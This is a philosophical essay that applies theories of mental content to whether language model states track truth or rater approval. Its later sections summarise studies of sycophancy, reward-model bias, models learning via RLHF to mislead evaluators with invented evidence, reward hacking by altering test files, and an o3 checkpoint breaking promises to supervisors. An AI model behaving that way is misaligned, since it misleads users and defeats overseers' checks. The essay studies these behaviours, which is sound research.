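A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause it. A fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. On Collier's version of teleosemantics, a state is about whatever it has the function of covarying with. The toad's cells covary with worm-like shapes and with prey, and selection favoured the cells for covarying with both, so Collier says they have both contents. The content "worm-like" explains how the toad processes what it sees, and "prey" explains why snapping is appropriate.

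This change makes approval a candidate again, even though the rating comes after the answer, much as a storm comes after the barometer reading. The 1,000 questions discussed earlier had 2,000 possible answers, of which half were true and half were approved. A state that occurs for exactly the true answers raises the probability of truth from 50 to 100 per cent and the probability of approval from 50 to 90 per cent, so it carries information about both.

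To eliminate mere correlates, Collier asks what selection would have favoured if the two properties had occurred separately. Toads would still have developed the same circuit if their prey had been worm-like but not brown, so their cells aren't about brownness. Applied to training, this test favours approval over truth, because training would have strengthened a state that tracked approved falsehoods but not one that tracked rejected truths. In RLHF, however, the same reasoning favours the reward model's score over approval, as the screening-off argument did. Collier's two contents don't resolve this either, since both truth and approval could explain why endorsing a claim is appropriate.

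An objection from Todd Ganson, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some independent support for dropping the causal requirement. Ganson argues that people judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with it but have no causal connection to it. Much of a model's evidence about truth may be similar. Careful spelling might go with accurate claims because the same writers take care over both, although the truth of a claim doesn't cause the careful spelling. However, Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories relying only on information attribute content to the wrong link in the causal chain. Collier's theory also relies on functions, so their criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But it must use functions alone to choose between links, since the nearer one always carries at least as much information.

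### Whether the theory extends to language models

Neander restricted her theory to perception partly because thoughts can be about things that don't cause them, such as tomorrow. Collier adds that a person can have the concept of a toad without being able to tell toads from frogs. If a model's state is more like a concept than a perception, it might be about truth even though the model can't distinguish truth from popular belief. The arguments for surface content would then no longer work.

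The state that promotes endorsement does seem more like a belief than a perception. States that register the language or tone of a prompt are better candidates for perceptual states, and on Neander's theory they are plausibly about features of text. According to Mendelovici and Bourget, she assumes that most other content ultimately derives from perceptual content, perhaps together with some core concepts. A model that receives only text would then have to build thoughts about Canberra out of states about words, and her theory doesn't explain how.

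However, one of Mendelovici and Bourget's criticisms makes the theory look better suited to models than to people. They complain that Neander set out to explain familiar experiences, such as tasting coffee, but gave a theory that fits the unconscious states described by cognitive scientists. A pattern of activation in a language model is more like the firing of a toad's T5(2) cells than like the taste of coffee. Researchers can study the activation and the firing in similar ways, by tracing how one part of the system processes what it receives from another.

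Even so, most prompts are new, and a theory for models must cover states whose strength never occurred in training. Neander allows a perceptual system to represent new values if its states have the function of mirroring similarities among the things they represent. Mendelovici and Bourget object that this leaves some contents indeterminate. They imagine a system with five states for different accelerations, where two of the states never occurred during selection. The selection history fixes the contents of the other three, but these two could be assigned accelerations in more than one way. A state that promotes endorsement more or less strongly could have the same problem. Its strength might represent how likely a claim is to be true or what proportion of raters would accept it. If training included only obvious truths that everyone accepted and obvious falsehoods that everyone rejected,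 the training history would fit both scales.

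## Do other theories of content pick out the truth?

On both Millikan's and Neander's theories, content depends a good deal on how the raters judged. Other philosophers have tried to specify content by what a creature can learn, by what stays constant while its evidence varies, by the task a system performs, or by what holds the candidate properties together. They developed these theories mostly for animals, and none of them discusses models trained on human feedback.

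### Learning new signs

Fred Dretske's paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) builds on the idea of indicating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defines indicating so that a state indicates something only if that thing is really there, which means a state cannot indicate something wrongly. To explain how a state can still represent something wrongly, Dretske proposed that it represents whatever it has the function of indicating, since things often fail to perform their functions.

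Dretske's best-known example is a group of ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can steer them up into that water, where they die. If the inner magnet's function is to indicate oxygen-free water, it has misrepresented where that water is. If its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. Dretske saw no principled way to choose between these functions. Garson quotes his verdict that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

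He thought this problem was less serious for more complicated creatures. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one triggers the same inner state, R. It would be arbitrary to say that R is about the sight of a snake when the sound triggers it just as well, so the natural candidate is the snake itself. But one could still insist that R is about "a snake-like sight or a snake-like sound".

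Dretske's answer appeals to learning. Suppose the rat can learn to treat a smell as a sign of snakes, and can later learn other signs, with no fixed limit. Any list of signs that fits R today may be out of date next month, but "snake" fits R throughout the rat's life. A creature that can keep learning new signs of one thing therefore represents that thing and not the signs.

An obvious weak point in the proposal is the claim that the list never closes. A rat has a short life and limited senses, so the list of all the signs it could ever learn is enormously long but finite, and it stays the same throughout the rat's life. Defending his version of the theory, Garson argues that R is never about a list of signs, even at a single moment, because no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to such a list. The mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs learning happens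 to recruit, since past rats didn't benefit from a disposition to respond to everything they might have learned.

This still leaves "some sign that learning has recruited" as a possible content. To exclude it, we have to ask why learning recruited those signs and not others, and the answer is that they were correlated with snakes. That question matters a great deal for language models.

### Constancy

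Peter Schulte prefers to rely on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a feature while the sensory evidence for it changes. He keeps Neander's idea that a perceptual state is about what its producer has the function of responding to, and adds three conditions:

1. **Constancy.** A constancy mechanism must produce the state. A toad's prey-detecting cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether it is far away and takes up 2 degrees of the toad's view or close by and takes up 32. No single pattern on the retina is present on all the normal occasions, but the object is.
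2. **Naturalness.** The content must be the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes. This rules out "one of these thousand retinal patterns".
3. **Immediacy.** Where two causes are equally natural, the nearer one is the content. In his example of the insects that potassium turns red, the toad's state is therefore about red.

Balthazar points out that the capacity for constancy has to have been used. If a species evolved under lighting so steady that each object always produced the same retinal pattern, that pattern was present on every occasion that mattered, and a mechanism that could have coped with variation makes no difference. He also doubts that constancy solves the problem even where the patterns did vary. A white object in dim light can send the same light to the eye as a grey object in bright light, so the visual system has to separate the object's colour from the lighting.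 Balthazar argues that some proximal stimulus still meets Schulte's conditions when we look at how it does this.

Garson makes three objections to Schulte. First, constancy mechanisms are a special case of what Dretske described, since they map many stimuli within one sense onto a single state, and Schulte gives no reason to exclude states that combine several senses. Second, the naturalness condition gives the right answer but seems ad hoc, whereas Dretske only had to observe that some animals learn. Third, the choice between red and potassium isn't a distality problem, because both are properties of the same insect. Schulte replied in 2022 that these objections fail and that Garson's Dretskean alternative has two problems of its own, one empirical and one about response functions that change. Change could cause trouble because, if the rat's mechanism gains a new function whenever the rat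 learns a new sign, its functions at any given time might match a list of signs after all.

### Many wordings, many raters

Suppose a state in a language model occurs whenever a text contains the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, whether in English, in French, in a row of a table or in a quiz answer. No single string of tokens is present every time, so Dretske's reasoning and Schulte's both count against the view that the state is about a string. Balthazar's qualification applies here too, because if the preference tuning used only English sentences, it didn't select the state for its response to French, although pretraining on many languages may have done so.

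The texts all make the same claim, and people can put a false claim into as many languages as a true one. Constancy across wordings is therefore evidence that the state concerns Canberra and capitals, but not that it has the function of occurring only when the claim is true.

The state that pushes an answer towards endorsing a claim is a better test, because it responds to many different claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, raters approve the true answer to 900 and believe a popular myth on 60 of the others. Suppose the raters ignore tone, and an editor rewrites every pair of answers in ten ways so that the true answer gets the confident wording as often as the false one.

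| What the model follows | Approved, original answers | Approved, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 90% |
| The truth, except on the myth | 96% | 96% |
| Confident wording | 80% | 50% |

Variety removes the advantage of confident wording but doesn't affect the other two rows. Raters like the myth just as much however the editor words it. Many different signs also point to approval, such as an opinion the user has expressed, a leading question, or a topic on which most people share a mistake. A state that responds to all of these passes the variety test as easily as one that responds to evidence.

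The test is weaker than it looks even against surface cues. If raters like a confident tone, the rewriting won't bring that row down to 50 per cent. Writers can also express confidence in many ways in any language, so a state that responds to confidence in general would be constant across wordings. Varied wording therefore mainly rules out narrow cues, such as the word "clearly" or a certain length.

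Varying the raters separates truth from approval better than varying the wording does. Suppose five groups of raters do equal amounts of rating, and each believes a different myth affecting 60 questions. On each of the 300 questions, four groups approve of the true answer and one approves of the myth, so if the prompt doesn't reveal who is rating, the model gets the most reward by giving the true answer. But if the prompt reveals the rater's opinions, the model can get more reward by giving each group its own myth. Varying the raters also doesn't help with myths that all five groups share.

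Dretske's learning condition suggests another way to separate truth from approval, which is to ask which signs training would teach the model to use. If the prompts included an extract from a reference work correcting a myth the raters believe, reward would teach the model to ignore the extract on those questions. If they included a remark that revealed the rater's opinion but had no bearing on the facts, reward would teach the model to use the remark. A state that comes to respond to the remark but not the extract is, by Dretske's reasoning, about approval. Where every useful sign of approval is also a sign of truth, his condition doesn't decide between the two. A released model also differs from the rat, which has its learning mechanism inside it. The model's weights usually stay fixed, and the mechanism that adjusted them belongs to the developers.

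Like Neander's theory, Schulte's rules out approval because the rating comes too late to cause the state. It can pick out the truth in some cases. If the temperature outside reached the model sometimes through a thermometer reading, sometimes through a user's mention of frost on the windows, and sometimes through a complaint about frozen pipes, only the temperature was present every time, so the theory selects it. If the temperature always came through a thermometer reading, the reading was present every time too, and the immediacy condition selects the reading. The naturalness condition is a problem, though, for a state that responds to claims of every kind. Canberra's being the capital of Australia and 17 × 24 being 408 are very different facts, and "one of the many things that are so" looks rather like a long disjunction.

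### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with what a system achieves and asks which correlations explain how it achieves it. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Producing it in the past helped to stabilise the behaviour, through evolution, through learning from feedback, or by keeping an organism alive. Alternatively, someone deliberately designed the system to produce it.

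Shea leaves design out of his account of where content originally comes from, to avoid circularity. His clause about staying alive applies only to organisms, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's continued use by satisfied customers.

The clause about learning fits preference tuning well. Money and social approval count as feedback, as do food and other things with a biological use. In one of Shea's examples, a child learns to clap because a parent smiles. The clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, whatever role evolution played. If a language model is like this child, its task is to win approval.

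Another of Shea's examples suggests a different task. ALCOVE is a small artificial neural network that classifies objects by features such as size and brightness. Shea supposes that it has been trained to sort objects into two boxes, and that training replaces the connection weights that lead to mistakes. He says its task function is to put objects of category A into box A. The network learned from a person's verdicts, but he doesn't conclude that its task is to satisfy that person.

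The difference seems to be that the verdicts on ALCOVE record which category an object belongs to, and Shea takes them to be right, whereas a parent's smile isn't a judgement about whether the clapping was correct. A rater's approval is partly a verdict on the answer and partly a sign that the rater liked it.

To choose between outcomes, Shea considers how directly each one stabilises the behaviour. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. In preference tuning, giving a true answer resembles moving the arm, and winning approval resembles getting the grape. This favours approval as the task, though in RLHF the reward model's score is more direct still. Which outcome is produced robustly depends on how the language model behaves. If it gives the same true answers to people with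 different opinions, it produces truth robustly and approval less so, but the reverse holds if it adjusts its answers to each person.

According to Shea, once we have identified a system's task, a state represents the condition whose correlation with that state plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs the task. The frog's state correlates with little black things, but this explains how frogs got fed only if we add that little black things are usually flies. The correlation with flies needs no such addition, so by this rule the state represents flies. Shea admits that some vagueness remains and says the frog represents something "flyish".

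Like Collier, Shea doesn't require a state's content to be among its causes, so approval is a candidate again. He even accepts that Pietroski's kimu represent the snorf-free direction. If the task is to win approval, a correlation with citations explains success only because raters like citations, and a correlation with truth does so only because raters usually approve of true answers. The state is then about what raters will accept. If the task is to give true answers, the state is about truth.

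Shea also offers a practical test, on which the best candidate for the content is the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if it became stronger and most damage it if it became weaker. Suppose a state currently leads the model to the true answer on 800 of the 1,000 questions, with its errors spread evenly across the questions the raters judge well and the ones they judge badly.

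| | Approved answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| The state as it is | 740 | 800 |
| If it matched the truth perfectly | 900 | 1,000 |
| If it matched approval perfectly | 1,000 | 900 |

Whether we take the task to be approval or truth, improving the match with that one helps most. The test's result therefore depends on what we assumed the task to be, so it can't settle the dispute for a single state.

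Shea's test is more informative when several states work together. Suppose the model that scores 960 points uses two states. One picks out the true answer to every question. The other detects the 60 questions affected by the myth and reverses the choice on those. If the first state is changed to match approval more closely, it picks the myth on those 60 questions. The second state still reverses the choice, so the model gives the true answer and the raters reject it. The total falls from 960 to 900. By Shea's test, truth is the better candidate for what the first state is about, even though the whole model's task is to win approval.

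Shea reaches a similar result about ALCOVE. Nodes in its middle layer respond to individual objects, and its output nodes respond to categories. Shea says that the middle layer represents individual objects. The test alone would also allow us to say that both layers represent categories, since confusing two objects of the same category does no harm, but this would leave out a step in how the network works. On his theory, a model trained for approval could therefore contain states about truth, about users' opinions, and about what will win approval.

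Using the same state for different purposes also narrows its content. Shea argues that some animals represent the number of things in a group, not just their total area, because the animals have been rewarded for choosing the larger number across many kinds of object. If a model used one state both to please raters and to solve mathematics problems with checked answers, truth would explain its success at both better than approval would.

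Shea's emphasis on explanation also avoids a problem with theories that choose the strongest correlation. Artiga and Sebastián describe a harmless fly that resembles a honeybee, so predators avoid both. If 40 per cent of these insects are bees and 60 per cent are flies, and a predator's alarm state is equally likely to respond to a bee or a fly, then flies cause 60 per cent of the alarms. But the predator avoids these insects because bees sting, and a theory that makes the alarm about harmless flies can't explain the avoidance. Similarly, the endorsing state of a model that encounters many plausible falsehoods might respond mostly to falsehoods and still be about truth, if the true claims explain why training kept that state.

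### What holds the properties together

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to choose between the properties that a detector picks up and the ones that make it useful. The detector exists only because these properties regularly occurred together, and he proposes that its content is the kind of thing that kept them together. For Democritus, the creature who eats whatever is orange and round, the procedure is:

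1. Start with the detectable property, being orange and round, and the useful one, being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that keeps them together. Here it is the reproduction of peaches, since peaches give rise to other peaches with the same properties.
3. Collect all the properties that this mechanism keeps together. The result is the kind *peach*, so the detector means that there is a peach.

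A cardboard orange makes Democritus misrepresent. If more than one mechanism qualifies, Martínez selects the one that holds the smallest set of properties together. Without this rule, Democritus's detector might turn out to be about the whole Earth if the Earth were one self-regulating system.

For the state that promotes endorsement, a detectable property might be confident wording, and the useful one is approval. The two could come to occur together in at least three ways. People who know a subject may write about it confidently, while raters who know it approve of what they wrote. Writers and raters may have grown up with the same beliefs, true or false, in which case the state is about popular belief. Or raters may simply like confidence, and then truth doesn't explain why the two properties occur together.

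Martínez's account suits truth best, but it is unclear whether even its procedure picks out truth. Peaches share a way of reproducing, but truths about capitals and truths about arithmetic have no common origin of that kind. True claims are connected with confident wording and informed approval because people check claims, correct them and teach the results. The kind that this work sustains is something like "well-established claim", and although most such claims are true, a few are false.

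In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga raises two objections to Martínez. First, patterns on the retina also occur regularly alongside peaches, and the procedure does not exclude them. Second, some of what animals represent, such as the colour red, may not be a self-sustaining cluster of properties.

Artiga's own proposal starts with Millikan's rule, which excludes the retinal patterns but leaves a set of properties that all helped. It then selects the property that best explains why the others occur together. For example, cystic fibrosis explains both a patient's inflamed lungs and his infertility, while neither symptom explains the disease or the other symptom. Similarly, an insect's being a mosquito explains why it is small, winged and nutritious, but its being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. So if dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, their prey-detecting cells would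 represent mosquitoes.

Of these proposals, Artiga's is the most promising for truth. It counts how many of the other properties each property explains. Suppose an answer is true and confidently worded, and well-informed raters believe it and approve of it. Its truth helps to explain the other three properties, because people who looked into the matter came to believe the claim and to state it with confidence. The raters' belief explains their approval, but their approval explains none of the others. Truth therefore ranks first and approval last.

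But on Artiga's proposal, the state can be about truth only if truth is among the properties that Millikan's rule allows. If raters approve of confident answers whatever the facts, we can explain the model's success without mentioning truth, so the rule excludes truth. The remaining candidates are confident wording and approval, and since the wording explains the approval, the state is about the wording. If raters go by popular belief, the state is about popular belief. Artiga's proposal therefore strengthens the case for truth when raters have checked the answers, but does little for it otherwise.

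It also faces the worry about whether truth is a single property. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and none of these explains the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that the content is roughly "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and thinks "bug" is a fair approximation. Similarly, people believe one claim because of the fact about Canberra and another because of the fact about 17 × 24, so "true" might be only a convenient label for a long list of such facts.

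Artiga argues that content should depend on what explains the other properties, partly because content should make sense of behaviour. Toads snap at bits of cardboard because they wrongly represent them as flies. In a language model, this consideration could favour either truth or approval. If a model repeats a myth to everyone, it may do so because it wrongly represents the myth as true. If it repeats the myth only to people who have said they believe it, approval is the better explanation.

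### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each theory to the state that pushes an answer towards endorsing a claim. "Cue" includes any feature of the text itself, including its tone and what it reports. Most of the assumptions are about how raters judged or which signs reached the model in training, so the same theory could assign this state different contents in two models with the same architecture.

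| Theory | Verdict | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Approval | The state succeeded by earning reward, and nobody checked the answers |
| Millikan | Truth | Raters, developers or users checked answers before rewarding them or keeping the model |
| Neander | Cue | Training favoured the response to the cue whether or not a fact lay behind it |
| Neander | Truth | The fact caused the cue, and training favoured the response to the cue as a means of responding to the fact |
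| Dretske | Undecided | Every sign the model learned was a sign of both truth and approval |
| Dretske | Approval | The model also learned signs of approval that have no bearing on truth |
| Schulte | Cue | Each fact reached the model through one kind of report |
| Schulte | Truth | Each fact reached the model by many routes, and truth is natural enough to be a content |
| Shea | Approval | The model's task is to win approval, and no other state corrects for raters' mistakes |
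| Shea | Truth | The task is to give true answers, or another state handles the raters' mistakes |
| Martínez | Undecided | Inquiry keeps truth, confidence and approval together, but also sustains some well-established errors |
| Artiga | Truth | Truth is part of what explains the state's success |
| Artiga | Cue | Raters responded to the wording whatever the facts |

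## What do models do when truth and approval come apart?

To test whether a model follows truth or approval, researchers need questions on which raters make predictable mistakes, so that the true answer differs from the one raters prefer. They can test whether it follows a surface cue by adding the cue to a poor answer or removing it from a good one. They then check which answer the model gives or its reward model prefers.

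These tests can't directly show what a state is about, because on the theories discussed so far content depends on history as well as present behaviour. If a model repeats a popular myth, the cause may be a state about truth that is mistaken or a state about approval that is working correctly. Behaviour does narrow down the candidates, though, because training can't have retained a state for anticipating raters' mistakes if the model never anticipates them.

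### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2. When a user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When a user challenged an answer by asking whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

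The team then looked for the source of this behaviour in 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. They used GPT-4 to label features of each answer, such as whether it was truthful, and worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. The prompt often reveals those views, so when a user is wrong, a model can predict the raters' mistake, which it couldn't do if the mistake were random.

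However, Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before it went through reinforcement learning, which then made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. A state that registers the user's opinion may have first helped the model predict how conversations continue, since people often agree with each other. If so, training on human feedback gave an existing state a further use.

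Newer models still tend to side with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The study's participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, so training on such ratings would reinforce the behaviour.

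In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become conspicuously flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought this had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

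The update included other changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of clicks. But it shows why a trial with users can miss the problem. If training has rewarded a model for pleasing users, the fact that they like it is poor evidence that its answers have improved. The withdrawal also matters on Millikan's account of function, which considers why a thing continues to be copied. OpenAI stopped running copies of this version because it was too eager to please, so in this case seeking approval counted against keeping the model.

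### Length and other surface cues

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual reward with one that measured only the length of an answer. Training on this reward reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF, which suggests that the ordinary reward had largely rewarded length. But a language model judged the answers. If it also rated long answers higher, both kinds of training could have scored well without making the answers more useful.

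A later experiment compares human raters with the reward models that developers train on their choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60 per cent of cases. In existing comparisons, human raters slightly disfavoured answers with these features (an average correlation of −0.12 with the rater's choice), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

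Editing one feature and measuring the score is the kind of experiment Sober recommends for separating causes from mere correlates. The result shows that these features raise the reward model's score. If a state makes answers vaguer and thereby raises the score, RLHF could retain it for that reason, even if no human rater ever approved of an answer for being vague.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it does so. They released it as a test case for people who audit models. Because they trained it to behave this way, it does not show how often ordinary training has the same result.

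A surface cue can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated learner whose reward depended only on a hidden quality of its actions. Some actions also had a trait that didn't affect reward but correlated with quality to a degree the experimenters could adjust. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality. If none of the available actions had the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

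The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, accounts for this. In its simplest form, which ignores changes during copying, it is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the trait and the reward go together. Suppose that half of 100 answers sound confident, and that 40 of the confident answers and 20 of the others earn one point each. If the next round copies only the rewarded answers, 40 out of every 60 will sound confident, and the frequency rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The equation gives the same rise, since the covariance is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6.

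The calculation doesn't depend on whether raters care about tone. If a model becomes more confident during training, there may have been selection *of* confidence without selection *for* it, as with the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. Editing a cue and seeing whether the reward changes therefore gives much stronger evidence about the cue's function than observing that it has become more common.

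### Answers that convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to evaluate answers in three to ten minutes, often too little time to check them thoroughly. RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18.3 points for programming problems. The tuned models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests the evaluators tried.

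Approval rose while accuracy did not, so this result is harder to explain as an honest mistake than a model's repetition of a myth is. Still, it fits two accounts of what happened inside the model. The model may have acquired a state that tracks what evaluators will find convincing. Or it may have learned to argue more persuasively for whatever answer it was going to give, which wouldn't require any state that separates what is true from what is convincing.

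### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct approach is to change a model's beliefs about what earns reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They use "grader" for whatever scores a model's answers, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. In their sense, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so a model that earns high rewards purely by habit doesn't count.

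The simplest design would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a model that reasoned it should follow users rather than the grader because graders would reward that. Its answer looked loyal to users, but by its own reasoning it was trying to please graders.

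Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' weights. They had a language model write a large collection of documents, including articles, memos and textbooks, set in a world where certain claims were true. They then trained the model under test on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction. For example, the documents might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and a community of users who prefer the longer for-loop. Both ways work, so neither is the correct answer. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't just imitate what it had read.

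The team trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. If *f* is one of the two styles, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and users don't − rate of *f* when users want *f* and the grader doesn't

If a model uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The second authority is needed because, in early trials where the documents described only one authority's taste, models inferred that other authorities shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to serve its users.

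The main experiment used four checkpoints, versions of a model saved at successive points during training. They came from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The team compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, a fictional EU law. With six pairs of authorities, three matters of coding style and two directions for each, the team had to train 36 separate copies of every checkpoint.

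Across 14 coding tests, the grader's average lead over each of its three rivals grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on two of the four tests the team examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

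| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything about the grader's preferences, so the documents about task completion didn't make an honest model dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed the model's behaviour. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

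To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

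They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by altering the test files, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheats, against 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the larger gaps suggest that training had produced something broader than that one behaviour.

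The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. Models sometimes failed to use implanted beliefs that they could recall when asked directly. One set of documents might also be more believable than the other, but this couldn't explain why the gap grows between checkpoints that received the same documents.

The rise may also not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on automatically checked answers, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor.

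*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports a related change in how often the model mentions that someone may be testing it. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, became more common when the model learned to imitate sample answers, fell sharply under DPO, and rose again when it was trained with checked answers. About three more weeks of that last stage roughly doubled their frequency. If both findings about Olmo hold, a model can become more alert to evaluation without giving the grader's wishes more weight.

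### What the o3 result implies about content

The o3 experiment doesn't show that the state which promotes endorsement is about approval. The grader in the documents is a program that scores code, and the beliefs the documents implanted concern style or honesty, not which claims people accept. When someone asked in a discussion of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* whether the method could measure sycophancy, the reply was that it probably could, but that the team had done little to explore other uses. A direct test would be to teach one copy of a model that raters believe a certain myth and another copy that they reject it, without changing the evidence about the myth itself.

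The model acquired implanted beliefs such as "the grader likes single quotes" by predicting text, and no reward ever strengthened those beliefs in particular. The earlier reinforcement learning shaped how the model uses such beliefs, so the experiment is evidence about what Millikan calls the consumer, the mechanisms that use a representation. The late checkpoint apparently has mechanisms that take in information about graders and adjust the answer to it, and these mechanisms need states that are about what graders want. That is a stronger reason to attribute such states to the model than the fact that approval was part of its training history.

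A model with states about graders may still have states about other things. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept a promise not to use a tool, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. It had the relevant information about honesty and acted against it. Shea's theory allows this, since a system whose overall task is to win reward can still contain states with other contents.

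Such a model may not be seeking reward itself. A reply to *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its own reward if it could. It says o3 is trying to "solve the task", and only in certain coding contexts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that could about as plausibly result from training. Functional indeterminacy therefore applies to a model's overall aims as well as to its single states.

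### Varied training

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking grows because it works in almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. Task variety may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

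Variety could have this effect because a trick that works in only one task can earn reward less often when training covers more tasks. If developers divide 1,000 rounds of training evenly among 10 tasks, the trick can earn reward in 100 rounds, and with 100 tasks it can do so in only 10. A strategy of working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at the start, though a lower starting probability requires more variety.

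But sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works across tasks, as seeking approval does. Training on varied tasks favours both strategies over narrow tricks, but it favours one over the other only if the grader makes mistakes. Dretske's appeal to learning has the same limit when every sign indicates both truth and approval.

The starting point may then matter more than the reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect in reinforcement learning. A strategy earns reward only when the model tries it, so the strategy it already uses most tends to gain most. If pretraining leaves a model with a strong habit of answering truthfully, accurate rewards might entrench this habit before pleasing the grader becomes common. The model would then be truthful partly because that strategy came first, and a function based only on its reward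 history wouldn't reflect this.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers could try to avoid the problem by replacing human raters with automatic checks, which flattery and a confident tone do not affect. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a coding problem, it runs unit tests, which check whether the code produces the right output for particular inputs.

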